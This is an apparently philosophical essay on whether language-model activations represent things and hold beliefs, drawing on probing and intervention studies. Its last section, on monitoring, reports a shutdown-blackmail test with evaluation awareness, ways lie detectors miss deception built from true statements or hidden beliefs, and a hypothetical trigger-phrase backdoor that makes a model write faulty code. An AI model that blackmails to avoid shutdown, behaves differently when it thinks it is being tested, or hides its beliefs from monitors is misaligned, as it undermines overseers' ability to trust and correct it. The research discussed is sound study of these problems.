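To test whether a network uses information about a property, a researcher reduces that information in the activations, leaves everything else in them unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the way one would expect. After "the man with the children", for example, a model might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing the information about whether the subject is singular changes these figures to 50 and 50, the model was using it. If the model switches to "was" instead, its output may be worse, but "was" is also singular, so the intervention has probably damaged something else.

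To test for misrepresentation, Harding uses inputs on which the model fails. The researcher changes the activations so that probes give the true answer, again leaving everything else alone. If BERT then gives the sentence about waltzes a higher probability of being grammatical, this is evidence that its original activations misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb.

Real experiments can only approximate these tests. The researcher's probe isn't part of the network, so it is a guess about how the later layers extract the information. Harding recommends training several probes. A researcher also can't check that "everything else" stayed the same, only that the properties she thought of did.

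### A direction for French

Suppose a researcher finds a direction from which a probe can tell whether a passage is in French. The probe gives each passage a score, positive for French and negative for English. She tries it on 10,000 new passages, half in each language, and it gets 98 per cent right. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

This establishes that the activations carry information, and one can calculate roughly how much. Before seeing the score, someone who has to guess the language faces one bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. If the probe is always 98 per cent confident in its answer, its average error, in the measure that information theory uses, is

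−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits

Harding notes that the remaining uncertainty can't be greater than this, so the activations carry at least 0.86 bits of information about the language.

The probe's score of 96 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that if someone gave every sentence its own number, the numbers would carry exactly as much information about any property as BERT's activations do. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that the result also depends on the probe and its training data, not only on the model. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), many early methods appeared to extract more information from random lists of numbers than from the activity of a trained network. The researcher should therefore run the same test on an untrained copy of her network. If the probe scores 96 per cent there too, training has added little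 that the probe can detect.

Even a good score on the trained network doesn't show that the model uses the direction. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes can reliably recover a linguistic property from models that can't use that property in their task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that activations may contain information left over from earlier processing that later processing doesn't use. The monkey's cell that predicted motion but affected nothing also carried unused information.

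The researcher now starts to intervene, and gets these results:

| What she does | What happens | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a probe on new passages | 98% right, against 60% on an untrained copy | Information |
| Moves French passages to the midpoint between the languages | Probability of a French next word falls from 97% to 52%, and the rest goes to English words | Use |
| Makes an equally large change in a random direction | It falls only from 97% to 96% | Confirms that the drop wasn't general damage |
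| Moves English passages to a typical French score | Probability of a French next word rises from 1% to 85% | Use, in a way that fits the label |

She still has no evidence of error in the model, because the 200 wrong classifications may be the probe's mistakes. Suppose the model continues 140 of those passages in the right language. Those 140 give no reason to think anything in the model was mistaken. It continues the other 60 in the wrong language, including an English restaurant review full of French names for dishes. The researcher moves each of these 60 to a typical score for its true language, and the model then continues 45 of them correctly. For these 45, she can say that the direction misrepresented the language of the text and that this is why the output went wrong. The other 15 failures must be at least partly due to something else.

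The direction might still represent that the next word is French, rather than that the text is French. The two usually occur together, but in an English passage that ends "the French for cheese is", only the next word is French. If the direction scores that passage as French and the model correctly produces "fromage", then "the next word is French" fits better as a label, and under that label the score was not a mistake. Information alone can't determine which of the two the direction represents, just as it couldn't determine what the frog's cell represented. Harding allows that if no intervention can separate two such properties, there may be no fact about which of them the activity represents.

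### Whether a representation must be able to go wrong

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees with Harding about information and use but drops the condition about misrepresentation. He also requires that the information help to make the system's behaviour robust, meaning that the behaviour survives small changes in circumstances. In one of his examples, someone has an accurate map of Toronto but always lines up the compass the wrong way round and so reliably gets lost. In another, a driver's map is right about the highways and wrong about everything else, but the driver never has any trouble because he keeps to the highways. Yetman concludes that whether a representation is correct doesn't by itself explain success or failure.

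He is right about that, but Harding's condition requires only that misrepresentation be possible, so the examples don't count against it. The map that is wrong about every side street misrepresents those streets even if no one drives on them. If a state met the other conditions but nothing could count as its being wrong, it would be hard to say how it differed from a relay like the firing pin in a rifle.

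Yetman's better objection is that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from any part of the city to any other, and something that represents French should likewise be relevant to more than one activity. The researcher could check whether the same direction also affects how the model translates a passage or answers a question about what language the passage is in. If the direction affects all of these in ways that fit the label, the label explains much more than if the direction affects only the next word.

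### Experiments that go beyond probes

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on records of Othello games, written as lists of moves. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. According to Yetman, they then trained it again without a quarter of the possible games, to find out whether it had memorised sequences of moves. When they tested it on the full range of games, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal, so memorised sequences can't explain its play.

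Researchers could use probes to read from the model's activations which squares were occupied and by which colour. They then altered those activations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of changing the activity that a probe reads as a black disc on square e4. After such changes, the moves that the model treated as legal shifted towards those that would be legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the model uses the information the probes found. It also shows what an error would be like, because the altered activity no longer matched the real game and the model's moves went wrong as a result. However, the experimenters caused the mismatch, so it doesn't show that the model's own mistakes arise in this way.

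*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment similar to the French example. The researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to look for features in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They prompted the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some features were active in all three languages, and others in only one. When the researchers replaced the features for one language with those for another, the model gave the opposite in the new language. They also had it complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". When they replaced the features they had labelled "Texas" with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento".

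The same study also looked at how errors arise. Claude usually declines to answer questions about people whose names are unfamiliar, but certain features that are active for well-known names suppress this response. When the researchers activated these features for an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model made up an answer to the question of which sport he played. They suggest that some of its ordinary false answers have the same cause, when it recognises a name but has little information about the person. A full test of Harding's condition would turn the features down in cases where the model had answered falsely without interference, and check whether it then declined to answer.

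### Feature splitting

The directions a sparse autoencoder finds depend on how many the experimenter allows it to use. With a few thousand, it might find one for French, and with many more, it might find separate ones for French recipes, French poems and French contracts. Researchers call this *feature splitting*, and Williams and colleagues report that researchers have no principled way to decide between the results.

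The two-unit layer shows one reason why this happens. A French recipe put the units at 0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder can rebuild these values by adding its "French" and "recipe" directions, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If it has a spare direction, it can point that one at 0.5 and 0.87 and use it alone at strength 1, which reduces the penalty to λ. The penalty therefore favors giving common combinations their own directions, whether or not anything else in the network treats them separately.

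Some researchers see splitting as a sign that they haven't yet found the network's true features. Williams and colleagues question whether there is one true set to find. Biologists explain the same animal by its organs, cells and molecules, and no single level is the real one. Williams and colleagues think that people should likewise judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and change what a network does, and that the best one may depend on the purpose.

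Even if they are right and what counts as a part of a network depends on the researcher, it doesn't follow that no part literally represents anything. A sentence and the words in it both have content, and nobody has to decide which are the true parts of a book. Suppose that removing the French direction spoils the model's continuations of all French passages, while removing the direction for French recipes spoils only its continuations of French recipes. Then the model uses the first direction for French and the second for French recipes, and perhaps each direction also represents what it is used for.

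Disagreements between two decompositions about what counts as a mistake are more of a problem. One autoencoder might rebuild the activity for a French passage from a single direction, "French", while another rebuilds it from "Romance language" and "northern Europe". If a Portuguese passage activates the "Romance language" direction, that isn't an error under the second decomposition, but it is under the first if the same activity is described as a weak "French". To choose between them, a researcher has to find out what the later layers respond to. If they respond to the two components separately, for instance by using only one of them to choose word endings, the second decomposition describes something that the first leaves out. Different later parts of the network might respond to different things, so more than one decomposition may pass this test. But many will fail it, as will any direction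 that exists only because of the autoencoder's penalty.

### Three verdicts on the same result

Suppose the French direction has passed every test. A realist like Shea would say that it literally represents French text, in his technical sense. Training gave the model a task function by adjusting it until it continued French passages in French, and the direction's correlation with French helps explain how the model succeeds. On this view, the model contained a false representation when it processed each of the 45 passages that the researcher corrected.

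Egan would accept that the direction is a real cause and that the interventions identified it. Her theory proper would describe the calculation that the layers perform on lists of numbers, along with facts about texts, such as that French words tend to follow French words. On her view, "French" is a gloss that shows how this calculation amounts to continuing a text in the right language, and the 45 errors are errors relative to that gloss. Someone with a different interest might prefer the gloss "French words come next".

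As-if theorists would say that the layers respond only to numbers, which mean nothing to them. Their view leaves less room for literal content in a language model than in a frog. For McDowell, the frog's eye at least serves an animal that is literally informed about its surroundings. A language model doesn't have to find food or avoid predators, so it is unclear whether it has any literal content for its parts to serve. For Searle, the model's input and output text has meaning only because people give it meaning.

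Egan, Shea and the as-if theorist would all expect the same experimental results. They would disagree about an untrained network whose connections matched the trained network's exactly by coincidence. Every test would give the same results on both networks. Egan could apply the same gloss, and the as-if theorist would again deny that the network had literal content. Shea would have to say that its direction doesn't yet represent French, because nothing has given the network a task. So anyone who thinks the tests alone settle the matter disagrees with at least one leading realist.

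### Text or the world

Being in French is a property of text, which is what a language model receives. It is harder to see how any part of a model that has only dealt with text could represent Warsaw or the colour turquoise. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this problem in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the people itself. Its replies may be convincing, but Bender and Koller say it has no way to connect the word "coconut" with coconuts.

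Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers whether a structural correspondence, like the one between a street map and a town, could make a model's internal activity represent things in the world. Researchers have found many such correspondences. In a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, words for similar colours produced similar activity in several language models, so the similarities in activity partly matched those between the colours themselves. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found dimensions along which a model's activity for historical events was ordered by date.

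Williams warns that a match with the world isn't enough, because it may occur by chance or be a side effect of a match with language. People who write about turquoise often mention blue and green, so a model that has learned which words occur together will have learned a structure resembling the space of colours. He therefore applies Shea's two further requirements, that later processing be sensitive to the internal relations and that the match matter to the model's success.

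On sensitivity he cites a 2024 experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. They told a model that the capital of France is Paris, then asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers the model added a particular list of numbers to its activity, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the experimenters added the same list while the model was processing other countries, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". Often the addition only moved the right city higher among the candidates, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. Still, the experiment suggests that the step from a country to its capital is the same for many countries, and that the model uses it.

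It is harder to tell whether success depends on a match with the world, because one first has to say what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it for a while. The model still answers "Warsaw", which is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people are likely to write.

Williams looks for the answer in how the model was trained. In the first stage, *pre-training*, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training adjusts it whenever the actual text is different. Truth plays no direct part, because a falsehood counts as the right answer if the text contains it. Many models then go through a second stage, in which people compare their answers and the training adjusts the models towards the kind people prefer. These people judge what the answers mean, and often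 whether they are true. Williams concludes that a model that handles only text could represent things in the world, but that further experiments are needed to show whether any actual model does.

A match between a model's states and the words themselves directly explains why the model predicts the next word, whereas a match between its states and facts about Poland explains this only if we add that people usually write the truth about Poland. A defender of pre-training might rely on the second kind of match and reply that a model predicts text well partly because its states match the world that the text describes. That match has the same weakness as the one between the register in Shea's robot and the brightness of the workbench.

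The second stage of training strengthens the case that the model's states have content about the world, but how much depends on how the answers are judged. If the judges rely on their own beliefs, training will favour whatever they take to be true, so judges who believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward the model for saying so. If they look the answer up, or if a computer program is rewarded only when it runs correctly, the reward depends on the facts. A realist should then be more willing to say that a state which helped earn the reward represents something besides text.

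## From what a part represents to what the whole model believes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a probe to tell from a language model's activations whether a sentence is true. Their title attributes knowledge to a part of the model and lying to the whole. Bennett and Hacker would call this a mereological fallacy, but the title would be puzzling even if a part could know things, because a liar has to believe that what she says is false. If an internal state "knows" that a sentence is false but the model as a whole doesn't, then the model is mistaken when it asserts the sentence, and isn't lying.

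### An early lie detector

Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made a true sentence from one row of a table of facts, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and a false one by using an entry from another row. They gave the sentences one at a time to two small models from Meta, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2, and recorded the activations in several layers. They trained the probe on five of the topics and tested it on the sixth.

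At the best layers, the probe was right 71 per cent of the time for OPT and 83 per cent for Llama 2, where guessing would give 50 per cent. When the researchers asked OPT whether each sentence was true, it was right at most 52 per cent of the time. The activations therefore carried information related to truth that didn't show up in the model's answers.

This result doesn't show that either model lied, because the researchers supplied the sentences in the main experiment. In a second experiment, OPT wrote 245 statements of its own, and human judges found about half of them true. The probe classified between 56 and 64 per cent of the statements correctly, depending on the layer. It reached 71 per cent at the best layer after the researchers raised the score a statement needed to be classified as true.

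Azaria and Mitchell's own explanation of why models produce falsehoods doesn't involve lying either. A model chooses one word at a time, and once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", there are few true ways to finish the sentence. GPT-4 finished it by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, when it is the second largest. Someone who makes a false statement this way may notice her mistake as soon as she finishes speaking, but she didn't set out to deceive anyone.

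### What the probes had found

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) doubted that such probes detect truth. They rebuilt the probe for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested it on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true.

| Sentences tested | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other topics, hardly any negations | 81–83% |
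| Negated scientific facts | Other topics, hardly any negations | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | All topics, plus negated sentences about companies | 53–60% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would get most negated sentences backwards and score about 18 per cent. The actual probes scored higher than that but below chance. Even after further training, which included the original version of every sentence in the test, they were only slightly better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann infer that the probes had learned to detect some other property that correlates with truth in the training sentences.

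There are many such properties, including being commonly believed and being easy to verify online. Adding negated sentences to the training set rules out some of them. But researchers can train a probe only on sentences whose truth they are sure of, and nearly all of those are also accepted by scientists and printed in textbooks. A lie detector would be most useful for sentences nobody can label in advance.

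Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels altogether in 2022. They trained a probe on pairs made up of a sentence and its negation, and required only that its scores be consistent. If *p* is the probe's score for the sentence and *q* its score for the negation, training makes this penalty as small as possible:

(1 − *p* − *q*)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving everything a score of 0.5. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 0.25, whereas 0.9 and 0.1 have a penalty of 0.01.

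When Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes in this way, the penalty was very small, but the accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. At two of the three layers they report, the probes had mostly learned to spot the word "not". They gave sentences without it an average score of at least 0.97 and sentences with it 0.04 or less, whether or not the sentences were true. Consistency can't single out truth, because the probabilities that a sentence has and lacks any given property, such as being "true and commonly believed", also add up to 1.

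Even a probe that tracked the truth might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what his uncle tells him, but the uncle doesn't believe them and buys shares based on his own bad advice. A probe could likewise extract the truth from activations that the rest of the model uses differently. This is why Levinstein and Herrmann adopt Harding's condition that the system must use the information.

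### Two mistaken inferences

Even if researchers solve these problems and find a state that represents a sentence as true, the model may not believe the sentence. A part of a person can represent something that the person does not believe. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A woman who has measured the lines believes that they are equal, but her visual system still represents one as longer.

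Such cases can arise even more widely in language models, because they process text of every kind. A model continuing a story in which London is the capital of France probably needs a state that represents London that way. A model predicting what a deceived character will do next needs a state that represents what the character believes. Neither state would show that the model shares the belief.

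If Fodor and Lycan are right about what beliefs are, it is sometimes correct to infer "the whole believes that *p*" from "a part represents that *p*", but only when the representation plays the role of a belief. This inference therefore requires evidence about the representation's role as well as its content.

The opposite mistake is to infer that because a model believes something, one of its parts says so. Nearly everyone believes that 5,318 is greater than 4, but few people have ever thought about it, and probably nothing in their brains represents this particular fact until someone asks. A model may likewise deny that Paris is in Norway, however the question is worded, because it works out the answer each time from where Paris is. A researcher who searches the activations for a state with the content "Paris is not in Norway" and finds none hasn't shown that the model lacks the belief.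 Even if she finds one, that state doesn't *say* that Paris is not in Norway, just as register *r* doesn't say where Shea's robot is.

Researchers can also look for a belief in the whole model's behavior. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) credits a model with a belief when it answers related questions consistently, and larger models pass these checks more often. This method can support a claim about what the model believes without locating the belief in any part of the model.

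### Four requirements for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations. They still look inside a language model because its behaviour consists only of text. Economists can measure people's beliefs by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect winnings from a bet. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like state, each a matter of degree.

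*Accuracy* requires the state to be usually right about things on which the model can be expected to have true beliefs. These include the location of Paris but not whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model succeeds, so there would be little point in calling the state a belief if it were wrong about nearly everything and this made no difference to the model's performance.

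*Coherence* requires the state to be consistent across sentences related by logic or meaning. It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. A method that identifies the model's belief about each of two sentences should also work when "and" joins them. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a state that represents it as both even and odd is incoherent. The early probes failed this requirement on sentences containing "not".

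*Uniformity* requires the state to take the same form across different subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works for plants. The evidence on this is mixed. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark followed up the criticism of the early probes by looking for directions that separate true sentences from false ones. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes work on such directions as compelling evidence that models have a linear representation of truthfulness. But Marks and Tegmark found that the direction could differ even between positive and negated sentences about cities. They also found that for more complex sentences, probes worked better at later layers, as one would expect if the model evaluated the parts of a sentence before the whole.

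Uniformity seems to matter more for measuring beliefs than for having them. A model might track the truth about cities and the truth about plants in two unrelated ways, and still use both competently. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though no single belief-like representation, and they call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. But uniformity is essential for someone who wants to use a probe as a monitor, because she will rely on the probe for subjects she couldn't train it on.

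To meet the requirement of *use*, the model must use the state as a belief when deciding what to write. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking a model whether a sentence such as "Paris is in France" was true, and changing the activations from the pattern for true sentences to the pattern for false ones. If such changes systematically make the model's answers worse, that is evidence that it was using the state to represent truth. But judging sentences true or false is only one task, and a belief should affect many. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, then asking the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If it now recommends the newspaper, the state is behaving much more like a belief.

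Testing whether a model uses a belief is harder than testing whether it uses a grammatical feature such as singular or plural, because the effect of a belief on behavior depends on what the believer wants. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one could both make good use of the true belief that a bridge is unsafe, the honest one by warning people and the deceptive one by sending them across.

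### Contents and attitudes

Beliefs depend on wants, which is one reason to distinguish finding a content from finding an attitude. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers argues that researchers should interpret AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as a belief, a desire or a degree of confidence that it is hot outside. One of his goals is *thought logging*, building a system that records all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time.

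An entry in such a log would need to record both a proposition and the model's attitude toward it. Suppose a probe reliably shows that a model represents the proposition that the user is a doctor. The model might believe it, doubt it, hope to find out whether it is true, or suppose it for the sake of a story. It might also represent it as something the user wants people to believe. These attitudes all have the same content, so a better measurement of the content won't distinguish between them.

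A truth probe partly identifies an attitude, because treating a proposition as true is a large part of believing it. But a model writing fiction may also have to distinguish what is true in the story from what is false in it. To tell belief from pretence, a researcher has to check whether the state the probe detects still guides the model after the story ends and someone asks a factual question.

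### Detecting an implanted thought

Stich's two tests for belief are access and inferential integration, and both concern how a state connects with the rest of the mind. Researchers have begun to test for similar connections in language models.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey introduced a test called *concept injection*. The experimenter finds a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, adds it to the model's activations, and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), his paper on these experiments, gives examples of the answers. After an injection of "poetry", the model reported something like an intrusion that seemed to be about language, or perhaps poetry. After "secrecy", it suggested that the thought might be about concealment, but added that it couldn't tell whether the thought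 had come from outside.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists Lindsey's four criteria for introspection. The model's report must be correct (accuracy) and depend on the state it describes (grounding). The model must not have inferred the answer from its own earlier output (internality), and it must represent that it is in the state (metacognitive representation). The last criterion is the hardest to establish, because adding a "poetry" pattern may simply make the model more likely to write about poetry, much as a song stuck in someone's head might slip into her conversation without her noticing.

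The model's claim to have detected something is better evidence than its naming the right concept, because the pattern for "poetry" has no direct connection with the idea of an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that a researcher named Godet tested whether an injection just makes the model say "yes" to any question. On a task that didn't involve answering "yes" or "no", the model still detected injections more often than chance.

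Lederman and Mahowald replicated the experiment with open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). They asked whether a model that detects an injection also detects what was injected. They examined the wrong guesses, since a model with partial access to the content should make mistakes that are related to it. They also checked whether injections made the models more likely to say "yes" in general or in this setting in particular. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, but they found evidence of introspection that these controls didn't explain. They think this introspection detects an injection but not its content.

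If they are right about these models, this access is very limited. A person who believes the shops are shut can usually say what she believes, not merely that something is on her mind. A model that detects a disturbance but has to guess its subject is more like someone who feels uneasy and doesn't know why.

### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, gives stronger evidence of access to content. The paper compares its findings with *global workspace theory*, according to which information in the brain becomes conscious when many processes can use it. The paper takes no position on whether language models have experiences.

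For each word in the model's vocabulary and each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the chance of the model producing that word, either immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand texts, which gave them a direction for each word. At any moment only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Like Gurnee and colleagues, I will call the active directions "the workspace".

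In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was active in the workspace just before the model answered, and when they replaced it with "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This isn't surprising, because they had chosen the directions for their effect on words. For a better test, they used another method to find patterns for concepts. They split each pattern into the small part that lay in the workspace, about 6 or 7 per cent, and the rest. When they swapped the small part for that of another concept, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

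The workspace also affects reasoning, which the choice of directions didn't guarantee. The model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and "spider" was active before it answered, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became "6". Over 50 such questions, such swaps produced the new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

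In another test, they made the same swap in prompts that asked different things about the same subject. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. The failures may mean that the model sometimes bypasses the workspace, or that the directions capture the workspace imperfectly. For instance, each direction stands for a single word or part of a word, but many concepts need more than one.

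These are Anthropic's findings about its own models. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the company was still revising the work, partly in response to their questions, while they wrote their commentary on it.

### The same information in two roles

One set of experiments bears on the difference between beliefs and subdoxastic states. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked which language a passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish.

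So the model seems to use one state to answer questions about the language and something else to write in it. In the earlier invented example, the direction for French affected which language the model continued in, a kind of task that swapping words in the workspace left unchanged. Such a direction might well represent French even if the model relies on something else when asked what language it is reading.

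In a similar experiment, the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width. It broke its own lines in about the right place, although no numbers were active in the workspace. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and the model answered "46". Changing the forties to sixties in the workspace changed this answer to "65" but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

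The information the model uses to break lines or to continue in Spanish resembles a subdoxastic state, because it guides one activity well and has little influence on anything else. The comparison isn't perfect, since people can't bring the stored rules of grammar to mind just by being asked about them, whereas the model could bring the line's width into the workspace. Hess's experiment with photographs is a closer comparison, because some of the men might have noticed the enlarged pupils if someone had asked.

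The contents of the workspace are more like beliefs, since the model can report them and combine them with other information, but they are not a list of what the model believes. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" became active. The model was in some sense thinking about oranges, but there was no claim about them for it to believe. The workspace also holds only a few dozen words, too few to contain everything the model might believe. Similarly, a person can locate many more cities on a map than she is thinking of at any moment.

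The contents of the workspace therefore resemble passing thoughts more than standing beliefs. A belief might instead correspond to the model's tendency to bring the right content into the workspace whenever a question or task calls for it. That tendency would belong to the whole model, and a snapshot of the activations wouldn't show it.

### What a monitor can report

Several companies and research groups hope to monitor AI systems by reading their internal states, and to catch a model that believes one thing and says another. Gurnee and colleagues tried their method on a test in which the model reads a company's emails. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the model down that day. Before Sonnet 4.5 began its reply, the active words included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder".

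A monitor that treated these words as intentions would have reported that the model was about to commit blackmail, but the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of the test. Gurnee and colleagues say more cautiously that the words show the model considering coercion. The list of words doesn't establish even that, because the same words could appear if the model only recognised that the emails make blackmail possible, or expected a story about it.

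The evidence is better for another claim, that the model recognised the situation as a test. Directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active as it read the emails, and in 71 per cent of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. After the researchers removed these directions, it wrote this in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 runs out of 180. Together, the internal state, the model's own statements and the effects of the intervention are a reasonable basis for saying that the model, and not just some part of it, took the situation to be a test.

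If a monitor finds nothing suspicious, that is weaker evidence than it may seem. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model might carry out a well-practised kind of misbehaviour without involving the workspace, just as it can continue a passage in Spanish without involving it. Deception also doesn't require lying. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models reliably mislead people with statements that aren't false. A seller who says that a car has had only one owner, but doesn't mention that the owner crashed it twice, believes what she says, so a probe for statements that the speaker represents as false would not detect her deception.

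Lie detectors also do worse on models that have learned to conceal something than on models following an instruction to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 31 open models instructed to lie, and the detectors worked better on the more capable models. He then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, which he had verified from the models' written reasoning and their behaviour on other tasks. The detectors that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse. One that read the models' written reasoning still reached 82 per cent, but partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

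Someone who monitors a model's internal states can report that a certain state usually accompanies false statements, or that suppressing it changes what the model does, without claiming that the model believes anything. To say that the model believes its statement is false, she also needs evidence that the state affects the model's answers and choices across a range of tasks, as a belief would.

Attributing an intention to a model takes even more evidence. Suppose a model has learned to write faulty code whenever a certain phrase appears in its instructions, and a probe perfectly detects when this happens. The model might be trying to sabotage the user's program or just reacting to the phrase, and the probe's reading could be the same either way. To find out which, a researcher could correct the faulty code and see whether the model looks for another way to make the program fail.
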